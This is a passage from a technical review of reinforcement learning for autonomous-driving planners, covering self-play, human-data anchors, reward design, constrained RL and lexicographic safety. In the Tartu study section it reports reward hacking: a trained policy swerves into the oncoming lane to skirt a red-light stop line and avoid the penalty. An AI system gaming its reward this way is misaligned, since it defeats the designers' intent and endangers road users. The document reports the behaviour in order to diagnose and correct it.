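*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies with the same network design, one that copied human driving and one that learned in simulation from a teacher trained by self-play. The second policy drove all the simulated vehicles during its training, and the teacher supplied a good trajectory from each situation they reached, including those that followed the policy's own mistakes. When the researchers started both policies near a road edge, the self-play policy slowed and steered back into its lane, while the imitation policy turned too little and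 drifted off the road.

That is only one example, but a benchmark with many displaced starting positions gave a similar result. The self-play policy stayed on the road in 92.9% of cases and the imitation policy in 88.4%. An imitation policy trained with additional recovery examples stayed on the road in 91.6% and had the best overall score of the three. Self-play and added recovery examples are therefore both ways to supply the missing situations.

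In another simulator, the imitation policy's average collision speed was 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the self-play policy. The imitation policy still scored better in the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause a crash. Rowe and colleagues found that it often outran those vehicles, while the self-play policy yielded and got stuck.

Safety drivers' takeovers also provide some of the missing data, without requiring a crash. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the six seconds of driving before a takeover as a negative example and the human's recovery afterwards as an example to copy.

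### Human data as an anchor

Reinforcement learning can provide the crashes and recoveries that human logs lack, but a policy trained only by self-play may develop habits that people don't expect. Researchers can limit this with an anchor, a model of human driving that stays fixed while the policy learns. A penalty grows as the policy's choices move away from the anchor's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

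D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), summed over all actions *a*

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) use a large model of human traffic as the anchor. Their policy receives a reward for reaching a goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. They also add a bonus for actions that are likely under the anchor and subtract a multiple of the divergence D(policy ‖ anchor), which is large when the policy often chooses actions that people almost never take. The divergence term had the most effect. With it, they could drop the reward for reaching the goal, which had encouraged unnatural acceleration.

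Anchoring raised the policy's score for resemblance to human driving from 0.710 to 0.741, while the best imitation model scored 0.766. Chang and colleagues report that their policy collided and left the road less often than that model, which had a collision rate of 6% and a road-departure rate of 9%. They designed the policy mainly to simulate other traffic in tests, not to control a real car. They also warn that a policy can lose points for resemblance by taking a safe alternative route and gain them by repeating a false collision caused by sensor noise.

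An anchor trained on much less data can also help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained an anchor by imitation on 30 minutes of driving by Waymo's expert drivers. They then trained a new policy by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for a collision or road departure, and a penalty of 0.075 × D(anchor ‖ policy). This version of the divergence is large when the policy gives too little probability to actions that people often take.

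They tested each policy in 10,000 short scenarios among vehicles that followed recorded paths:

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds but road departures more than doubled, so the combined rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The drop in collision severity was clearer. Among the at-fault collisions of the policy without an anchor, 23% changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2% for an anchored policy.

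Anchored policies also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a drive, compared with 3.8 seconds without an anchor. The discount factor of 0.99 per step helps explain the difference, because it makes reaching the goal worth 30% more at 3.8 seconds than at 6.4. Human data made the policy more cautious in this experiment because the policy without an anchor drove much faster than a person.

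Because the drives were so short, an at-fault collision rate of 0.6% to 0.7% still means about one such collision every quarter of an hour. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, the rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some collisions were unavoidable because the recorded vehicles couldn't react to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test the policy on real roads.

### How human-like the speed should be

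The main argument for human-like driving is that other people can predict it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) found that nearly all the collisions it covered involved a rule violation or other lapse by another road user, and stressed that automated cars need to behave in ways people can interpret. Bogdoll and colleagues also argue that a car needs to be somewhat flexible about rules, as people are, to keep traffic moving.

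Kurenkov and colleagues argue that copying human drivers is not always desirable, because road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, mostly through human error. A policy that matched average human driving perfectly would also match its crash rate, and one that only resembled it closely might crash more often. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the imitation model resembled human driving most closely but had more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the anchored policies.

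Bogdoll and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how copying human speeds would affect travel time and safety. If drivers in free-flowing traffic average 3% over the limit, obeying it would add about two seconds to each minute of driving. Elvik and colleagues' exponents imply that the same reduction in mean speed would cut injury crashes by about 12% and deaths by about 17%, though the benefit for a single car is less certain.

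Predictability seems a weak reason to give up that benefit on most roads, because more than 60% of drivers in the Waymo data kept to the speed limit. It is a better reason to copy how people signal, yield and choose their path. The case for matching traffic is stronger on a highway where nearly everyone speeds, but a policy trained on those drivers would copy their speed whether or not it was safer.

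## Learning the trade-off from rewards and simulated experience

Reinforcement learning lets a planner learn from crashes, which recorded human driving lacks, because a simulated car can crash as often as training requires. How the planner trades speed against safety then depends on the reward the designer wrote and on how often the simulator produces each kind of danger.

### From experience to a choice of speed

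Many learned planners estimate a value for each action as well as for each situation. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the planner picks the action with the highest Q. Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Li and colleagues describe, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

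Here *r* is the reward the car has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action available there. As before, γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct.

In the earlier example, a car passes a row of parked cars in 12 seconds at 30 km/h or 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. Each second adds one penalty point. This time, someone steps out once in every 100,000 passes, far enough ahead for a car at 30 km/h to stop. A car at 50 km/h hits the person, and the designer has set the penalty for that at a million points. The true average penalty is 7.2 + 10 = 17.2 points at 50 km/h and 12 points at 30 km/h, so 30 km/h is the better choice.

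After a long run of safe passes, the estimated cost of driving at 50 is 7.2. With α at 0.001, a crash raises it to about 1,007, and the planner switches to 30. If the simulator keeps trying both speeds, which it must do to learn, each safe pass at 50 then removes a thousandth of the excess. After about 5,300 safe passes, the estimate drops below 12 and the planner goes back to 50. Since a crash happens once in 100,000 passes, the planner prefers 50, the wrong speed, about 95% of the time, even though its estimate is correct on average. With a crash penalty of 200 points, one crash would add only 0.2 points, too little to change the choice.

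A much lower learning rate would average over more crashes, but the planner would need millions of passes to learn anything. Neural networks help by applying what they learn on one street to similar ones, but this also means that safe passes on other streets lower the estimate again.

The discount factor makes a distant crash count for less, and it also makes an early arrival worth more, so a planner may hurry even if its reward has no term for travel time. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses a discount factor of 0.99 with five steps a second. At that rate, arriving two seconds sooner makes the arrival bonus worth about 11% more.

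DriveZero's teacher planner can also use its value function while driving. It samples up to 64 possible actions, simulates five steps after each, and adds the estimated value of the situation at the end. It replaces its default action only if another scores clearly higher. This search raised its average score on six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57. However, the search relies on the value function's estimates, which may be wrong about dangers that were rare in training.

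### When the data contain no crash

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is

P(no crash) = e^(−distance × crash rate)

If crashes occur on average once per million kilometres, 500,000 km of driving experience has a 61% chance of including no crashes and a 30% chance of including exactly one. With one crash, the estimated rate would be two per million kilometres, twice the true rate. No count gives the true rate, because the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.5.

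Comparing crash rates at two speeds is even harder. If driving faster doubled the crash rate, a system that drove 500,000 km at the faster speed would still have a 37% chance of having no crashes. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 20 million km of driving at each speed.

A fast simulator can cover that distance in a few hours. But how often dangers occur in it depends on its designer and on how the simulated road users behave. If people step out from between parked cars ten times as often in the simulator as on real streets, the planner will learn to drive too slowly past parked cars. If they never step out, it will learn that passing at 50 km/h is safe. More simulated driving makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

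### Training on extra danger

Crashes are rare, so one approach is to oversample dangerous scenes, which means training on them more often than they occur. PlusAI trains its automated trucks in simulated traffic because the most dangerous interactions are rare, according to its paper *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Oversampling distorts the trade-off unless the designer corrects for it. On a wider street where someone steps out only once in a million passes, the true penalty for passing at 50 km/h is 7.2 + 1 = 8.2 points, so 50 is now the better choice. If training includes the dangerous scene a thousand times as often as it really occurs, the learned penalty rises to about 1,007 points and the planner slows to 30 unnecessarily.

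The usual correction is to give each oversampled scene a smaller weight, here one thousandth. This returns the average to 8.2 points and makes it much steadier, because it is now calculated from about a thousand crashes per million passes instead of one. The designer still has to know how often the scene occurs in real traffic. The designer can estimate this roughly from the driving log if the scene was copied from one, but needs other data if the scene was invented.

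Some experiments omit this correction. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, used a simulated highway where another vehicle brakes to a sudden stop or cuts in during every drive. This is a good way to practise emergencies, but the cars learn a cruising speed suited to a road where an emergency happens on every trip.

A related method discards samples in which an action turned out about as well as the value function predicted. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called advantage filtering, where the advantage is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. On an empty straight road the advantage is close to zero, so the policy would learn little from the sample. The filter discarded every sample whose advantage was below 1% of the recent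 maximum, which removed about 80% of the data and made training 2.3 times as fast. A policy trained without the filter levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

This filter could also bias the choice of speed. In the parked-car example, a crash penalty of a million points would set the cut-off near 10,000 points. Every safe pass would fall below it, so the planner would learn only from the crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used penalties of only a few points, so any such bias was probably small.

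### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator for training by self-play. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single network controls all of them, from pedestrian-sized to lorry-sized. The network gained experience equal to 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of driving in under ten days on one eight-processor machine, without any human data.

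The scale of training mattered for difficult manoeuvres. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes of traffic into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only those in the right-hand lane got through. It took 100 billion steps for all of them to merge reliably. The learned value function also gives low values to a car that enters a sharp corner too fast or closes quickly on another vehicle, although the reward has no term for either situation.

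The policy also receives its own reward weights as an input, a technique called reward conditioning. At the start of each simulated drive, every car gets random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and other terms. Some cars therefore drive cautiously, while others run red lights or occasionally drive against the traffic. Each car receives only its own weights, so it has to cope with other cars that behave unpredictably. A designer can later choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the policy.

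The collision weight may affect ordinary driving less than some other settings do. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy with 200 random sets of weights in nuPlan scenes and looked for the settings that best explained the differences between trajectories. The top six did not include the collision weight and instead concerned lane position, heading, comfort and how close the car had to get to its goal.

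The reward allows a rough estimate of the implied exchange rate between delay and collisions. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and a collision loses between 0 and 3 points, depending on the weight, plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. The explicit penalty for time is negligible, so most of the incentive to hurry comes from the discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If the rest of a trip is worth 4 points, each second of delay loses about 0.013 points. At the most cautious setting, a crash at 10 m/s loses 4 points, equivalent to about 300 seconds of delay, plus any later rewards it prevents. That is close to the 200 seconds in the 2018 intersection study and far too low for a real street.

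Even so, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash of any severity per 24,800 km in a San Francisco study. The test was much easier than real traffic. Every car ran the same policy at a cautious setting and made decisions about five times as often as in training. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others.

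A low crash penalty can still produce this few crashes if avoiding them takes almost no time. The policy received the exact positions of the nearest vehicles, and those vehicles drove as carefully as it did, so it seldom had to choose between a delay and a risk. The 3 million km are therefore good evidence that the policy can avoid traffic it can see, but only weak evidence of how it would trade speed against safety when it has to. The simulator did not explicitly model objects that block the view, so the policy had little chance to learn to slow down where a person might be hidden behind a van.

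The policy also did well among traffic it had not trained with. It scored 93.8 on a nuPlan test where the previous best was 92.2. *DriveZero* reports a score of 94.3 for its own planner on the same test. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged the policy at fault in five. Most of the rest began with vehicles already overlapping or involved other cars swerving into the policy's car. The policy also drove 7% farther than the human drivers in the same scenarios.

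### The Tartu study

*TerraZero* (2026), a later self-play project, points out that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps. Sisask et al., at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried a similar approach on a detailed map of their own city, with 436 km of lanes, because they hope to run the policy on a real car there. Their reward has eight terms, where *v* is speed in metres per second and one step lasts a tenth of a second:

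| Event | Reward | Range of the random coefficient *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | none |
| Hitting a vehicle | −*C* × (1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | −*C* × (1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | −*C* | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −*C* per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Driving away from the preferred lane position | about −*C* per metre per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
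| Facing against the lane direction | up to −*C* per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | none |

The collision penalty grows with speed, but much more slowly than the harm. Between 50 and 68 km/h it rises by about a fifth, while a pedestrian's risk of death rises fivefold on Monfort and Mueller's curve. The coefficient also multiplies the whole penalty, so a car with a coefficient of zero gets no penalty for a crash at any speed. Gigaflow keeps the speed part separate from the coefficient, so even the most careless car loses 1 point for a crash at 10 m/s.

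The total penalty for a collision also jumps at a coefficient of 0.5, because a collision ends the drive only above that value. The car then loses all its remaining waypoints, which can be worth up to 2 points.

Sisask et al. trained two small networks for eight to ten days each. One, a Deep Sets model, summarises each group of nearby objects separately, while the other, a Transformer, can relate every object to every other. They tested both with the coefficients set to their most cautious values. The CARLA figures in the table are overall driving scores out of 100.

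| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes, score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV, score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6, score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Waymax, distance compared with human drivers | 137% | 120% | 107% |

In Waymax, the policies that covered more distance also collided more often. The faster policies may also have been less skilled, so this doesn't show that speed caused the collisions. Many of the failures that Sisask et al. inspected involved too little clearance, for example from the road edge or when passing.

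On CARLA, the Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. Part of the gap in scores comes from the maps, since Gigaflow had trained on versions of CARLA's maps and the Tartu policies had not. Gigaflow also had a network about ten times as large and far more experience. But experience alone doesn't explain the results. The Transformer had about half as many collisions in Waymax as the Deep Sets model, even though it trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets model on 630.

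### When crashes are cheap

The random coefficients let Sisask et al. measure how the penalty for a crash affects the number of crashes. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a collision coefficient below 0.1, although 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Both vehicles had a coefficient that low in 8% of collisions, compared with 1% of random pairs.

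By these figures, a pair with one careless driver was about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none, and a pair with two was about 13 times as likely. If one driver was careless, the other's coefficient made little difference, so a careful car could do little to protect itself. The careless cars' share may be somewhat inflated, because they kept driving after a crash and could crash again.

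A higher penalty reduces crashes only up to a point. Cars with a very low coefficient for hitting the road border hit it more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. Sisask et al. suggest that beyond this point a car gains little by touching the border. To reduce crashes further, a designer needs a more skilful policy or better information.

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the reward strongly favours speed. They compared several planners, including a standard reinforcement learning method, in two dangerous simulated situations: a left turn across traffic and pedestrians, and the highway with sudden emergencies. At the left turn, the standard method drove fastest but collided much more often than their own method, which adds a separate limit on predicted risk. On the highway, the standard method also drove fast at the expense of safety. Ten human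 drivers in a driving simulator drove more slowly in both situations but often failed in the highway emergencies.

The reward helps explain this. In these situations, the car earned points equal to a fifth of its speed in m/s at every step and 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for a crash. At 10 m/s, it earned 2 points per step, twice the penalty for a crash. The main deterrent to crashing was losing later rewards, including the 100 points. A car that drove well and crashed halfway would still have scored more than one that stayed parked, so this reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues proposed in 2021.

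On the longest of the other routes, the standard method crashed about 560 times in 2,000 practice drives and still crashed in 24% of test drives, so a lack of crashes to learn from can't explain its poor record. The low penalty is a likely cause, though 2,000 drives is also very little practice compared with Gigaflow. The experiment is better evidence against this reward than against reinforcement learning in general.

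### What the reward has to state

A policy learns to avoid whatever the reward penalises, which may differ from what the designer intended. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection. Sisask et al. reviewed 110 cases in which CARLA recorded the Transformer running a red light. About 16% involved reward hacking, in which the car steered into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and rejoined its route without a penalty. This manoeuvre is more dangerous than running the light.

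Of the other terms, the penalty for facing against the lane direction was the most likely to prevent this behaviour. But even if the simulator applied that penalty in the oncoming lane, two seconds there would lose at most 0.5 points, while crossing the red line would lose up to 1. Sisask et al. suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane the car uses. They also note that Gigaflow modelled lights in much the same way and rarely ran red ones, so the loophole does not always lead to this behaviour.

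The other 84% or so of the violations arose because the two simulators define a red-light violation differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. Training did not penalise this second case, so the policy did not learn to avoid it.

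Discounting future rewards can also make running a red light score higher than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training because longer waits would have encouraged cars to run them. If the rest of a trip is worth 4 points, waiting ten seconds loses about 0.13 points under their discount factor, while waiting a minute loses about 0.73. A car penalized 0.5 points for running the light would therefore wait ten seconds but not a minute. They report that the trained policy still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

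A planner learns a rule that its reward leaves out only where breaking that rule tends to cause a crash. The Tartu reward, for example, has no term for stop signs. Sisask et al. watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them the car had nobody to give way to, in 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

The researchers also built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car from a side road would collide if neither slowed. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scenario. Copies of one policy can coordinate in this way because they behave alike, but a human driver on the side road would expect the car on the main road to go first.

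Crosswalks gave a similar result. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the policy let the person go first in 85% of cases, usually by driving behind them, and cut in front in the other 15%. When the pedestrian was waiting at the roadside, it stopped in only 39% of 64 cases. Driving past someone who is standing still rarely causes a collision, so the reward did little to encourage stopping.

This could change if the reward penalized driving past a waiting pedestrian, which it currently does not. Waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit and earn 0.25 points each, so a second of driving is worth about 0.05 points. A six-second stop for a pedestrian therefore loses at most about 0.3 points, plus small amounts for braking. A penalty somewhat above that should make stopping the better option.

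These policies learned from experience how cars move, which gaps are wide enough and how to merge. The designer still has to specify in the reward how much a death matters compared with a minute of delay, and who has priority when either order would be safe. Some of these judgements are hard to express as a formula. For example, Sisask et al. have not found a general way to determine whether a car has properly given way at a stop line. They suggest that human driving data could supply judgements that are hard to write into the reward.

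## Training methods that put safety before speed

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on risk and finds the crash penalty that keeps the policy within that limit during training, rather than fixing the penalty in advance. Lexicographic training ranks safety above speed. An action filter blocks unsafe actions regardless of what the policy has learned.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

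Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two totals for each drive: a reward for progress and comfort, and a safety cost, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The task is to

maximise average reward, subject to average safety cost ≤ *d*

The chance constraints described earlier cap the risk of one plan, whereas this cap applies to the average over many drives. The usual method trains the policy to maximise

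average reward − λ × (average safety cost − *d*)

and updates λ, the multiplier, after each round of practice:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured safety cost − *d*))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. λ rises while the policy exceeds the cap and falls when the policy is within it. The step size η sets how quickly λ changes.

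Suppose the cap is 10 crashes per 1,000 practice drives, and λ starts at 20 and rises by one point for each crash above the cap. Riskier driving saves travel time worth 20 points for each extra crash, so training makes the policy riskier when λ is below 20 and more careful when it is above. In this simple model, the number of crashes changes by 20 − λ each round.

| Round | Crashes per 1,000 drives | λ after the update | Change in crashes |
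|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 + 5 = 25 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 + 0 = 25 | −5 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 − 5 = 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 | +5 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 + 0 = 15 | +5 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 0 |

Round 7 is the same as round 1, so the cycle never ends. The six rounds average exactly 10 crashes per 1,000 drives, but a developer who stopped after round 6 would have a policy that crashes 15 times per 1,000. The swings occur because λ adds up past excesses, so it stays high for a while after the policy has become safe enough.

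In practice the swings often shrink, because each further increase in risk saves less time. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the policy and λ together follow the equation of a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. They reduce the swings by making λ also respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. In the example, adding half the current excess to λ would give 15, 7.5, 6.3, 9.4 and 11.6 crashes in the first five rounds, and the rate would then settle at 10. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer controller for the same purpose, tested so far only in simulation.

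A realistic cap on crashes is also hard to train with because crashes are so rare. Suppose the cap is one crash per million drives and each round has 1,000 drives. A planner that crashes at exactly the capped rate will have no crash in about 999 rounds out of 1,000, and λ will fall towards zero during those rounds. A single crash then makes the measured rate for that round a thousand times the cap. The method therefore works best with a safety cost that occurs often, such as following too closely, and the designer has to assume that this cost rises and falls with the real danger.

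### Moving weights in a driving test

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They took a vision-language model that had learned to drive by imitation and trained it further on about 11,000 recorded scenes. The main reward covered progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. Three caps each limited one kind of failure to at most 1% of trajectories: causing a crash, leaving the road or going against the driving direction. The caps' multipliers and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1, so more weight on safety meant less on progress.

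In about the first 1,000 training steps, the policy learned to stay on the road, but the weight on the main reward fell and the policy made less progress. Around step 2,500 it began to crash more often, and the crash multiplier rose sharply. The relative weight of progress and crashes therefore changed during training, and nobody chose its final value.

The table gives results on real test scenes. Progress is relative to the rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

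| Further training | No at-fault crash | Stayed on the road | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Fixed weights tuned by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Caps with multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
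| Caps with multipliers, older algorithm (PPO) | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The capped policies gave up progress for safety, while the policies trained with fixed weights gave up safety for progress. Training directly on the benchmark score also worked poorly, even though that score drops to zero after any crash. If every trajectory the policy tries in a scene scores zero, the policy can't learn from those scores which trajectory was closest to being safe.

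Neither capped policy reached 99% for avoiding crashes or for staying on the road. On synthetic scenes that test whether a car can correct its course, the first of the two avoided at-fault crashes in only 85.3% of cases and stayed on the road in 83.0%. The multipliers respond to violations in the training scenes, so a policy that meets a cap in training may still exceed it in other scenes.

The weight on safety can also vary from scene to scene while λ stays the same. The algorithm compares a group of trajectories for the same scene, and Girgis and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation within the group before applying the multipliers. This change raised the overall score from 0.74 to 0.77, but it also made the penalty for a violation depend on the group. If one of 16 trajectories leaves the road, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the penalty for leaving the road is about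 4.1 times λ. If eight of the 16 leave the road, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the penalty is only twice λ.

### What a cap on the average allows

Suppose 950 of every 1,000 drives use main roads and 50 pass a school. A policy that never crashes on the main roads but crashes on one in five drives past the school has 10 crashes per 1,000 drives, the same as a policy that crashes on 1% of drives everywhere. Both policies exactly meet the 1% cap.

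The policy also gains nothing by staying below the cap. In a small grid puzzle, Girgis and colleagues capped two kinds of unsafe event at 1% of the time. As training went on, the multipliers adjusted until the policy used more of the risk it was allowed.

One remedy is to have a second neural network estimate a separate multiplier λ(*s*) for each situation, as *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes for driving. A high multiplier near the school could then make the car slow down there, whatever its record on main roads. But according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks make the swings worse. They may also drop a valid penalty, because a hazard becomes rare in the training data once the policy avoids it. The paper proposes a steadier update and proves that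 it converges under standard assumptions.

Errors in the simulator can also skew the multiplier λ. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) trains its policy on trajectories generated by a learned model of traffic. If that model predicts too few cut-ins, λ will settle too low, and the policy will meet its cap in simulated traffic but not in real traffic.

### Lexicographic order and the missing axiom

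A lexicographic order puts any reduction in risk, however small, above any saving in time. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, worked out which assumptions about preferences lead to such an order. Ordinary utility theory starts from four axioms about lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
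- Transitivity: if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* at least as good as *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

A lexicographic order drops only the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that, at some probability of a fatal crash, a risky 10-minute trip is exactly as good as a safe 12-minute one. Shakerinava and colleagues replace it with an axiom they call Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery.

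Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers to compare in order. With a single kind of unsafe outcome, the list has two entries, the probability of safety and the expected utility if nothing goes wrong:

(*s*₁, *u*₁) is better than (*s*₂, *u*₂) if *s*₁ > *s*₂, or if *s*₁ = *s*₂ and *u*₁ > *u*₂

Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions, on the further assumption that past events do not affect preferences about the future.

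In general, no finite crash penalty in a weighted sum reproduces this lexicographic order, which rules out any added crash risk. If a crash is penalized as heavily as *W* seconds of delay, a planner that minimizes the weighted sum will accept an added crash probability below 5/*W* to save five seconds. Raising *W* lowers this threshold but never to zero.

A more complicated formula with a single output would also fail. At each risk level, the 10-minute trip must score higher than the 12-minute trip, which leaves an interval between the two scores. These intervals can't overlap, because every trip at a lower risk must outscore every trip at a higher one. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more risk levels between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such formula exists.

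A finite weight on risk can work for a fixed list of options. If the smallest difference in risk is one in a million and the largest time saving is a minute, any weight *W* above 60 million seconds ranks the options in the same order as putting safety strictly first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment, but a car on public roads keeps meeting new situations.

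They also prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many situations and actions and discounted rewards always has a best policy that never chooses at random, whereas a constrained problem may require random choices. For example, if the only options are driving fast, which causes 20 crashes per 1,000 trips, and driving slowly, which causes 5, and the cap is 10, then the best policy within the cap is to drive fast on one trip in three, chosen at random.

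Under the strict order, travel time would hardly ever count, because estimated risks almost never tie. If driving at 29 km/h is very slightly safer than driving at 30, the car must choose 29, and then 28 if that is safer still. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such orders suit only objectives that should not be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. Practical methods therefore add a threshold and treat any risk below it as good enough.

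### LexiSafe

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in ranked phases. It trains offline, using only recorded data, so learning doesn't require the car to crash. Each record contains a situation, the action taken, the next situation, a reward and a safety cost.

1. Two pairs of networks learn to estimate future reward and future safety cost, using only actions that appear in the data.
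2. In the safety phase, the policy copies recorded actions but gives each a weight of e^(−*A*_c), where *A*_c is the action's expected future cost compared with the typical action in that situation. An action that costs one unit more than usual gets a weight of 0.37, and one that costs one unit less gets 2.7.
3. In the reward phase, the same policy network trains further with weights of e^(*A*_r − λ*A*_c), where *A*_r is the corresponding advantage in reward. The multiplier λ rises when the estimated cost exceeds the threshold κ.

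With several safety costs, the method repeats the second step for each one in order of importance.

The reward phase is still a weighted trade-off. A fast action with *A*_r = 1 and *A*_c = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.6 when λ is 1 and 0.6 when λ is 3. LexiSafe ranks the phases of training, but in the last phase a large enough reward can still outweigh some added cost. The cost estimate that controls λ comes from the recorded data, not from test drives with the new policy.

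Yang, Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy from the safety phase satisfies

expected safety cost ≤ κ + *K* × *c* × *T*² × √(*C* × *m*/*N*)

Here *K* is an unspecified constant, *c* is the largest cost of a single step, *m* grows with the size of the network and *N* is the number of recorded steps. *T* is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Quadrupling the data halves the excess over κ. But with the researchers' γ of 0.995, *T* is 200, and even if *K*, *C* and *m* were all 1, reducing the excess to *c* would take 1.6 billion recorded steps. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose.

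The main assumption about the data is that no combination of situation and action is more than *C* times as common under the new policy as in the recordings. If the new policy can reach a situation that the recordings don't contain, no value of the coefficient *C* is large enough. The theorem also covers only the safety phase. A second theorem limits how much reward the final policy loses, but neither theorem limits the final policy's safety cost.

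The main tests used 12 simulated tasks with walking robots, balls, toy cars and drones, and ran each task 250 times. The table compares LexiSafe with two earlier methods: LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward, and FISOR, which uses hard constraints. The cost limit is 1.

| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium (5 tasks) | Cost | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym (7 tasks) | Cost |
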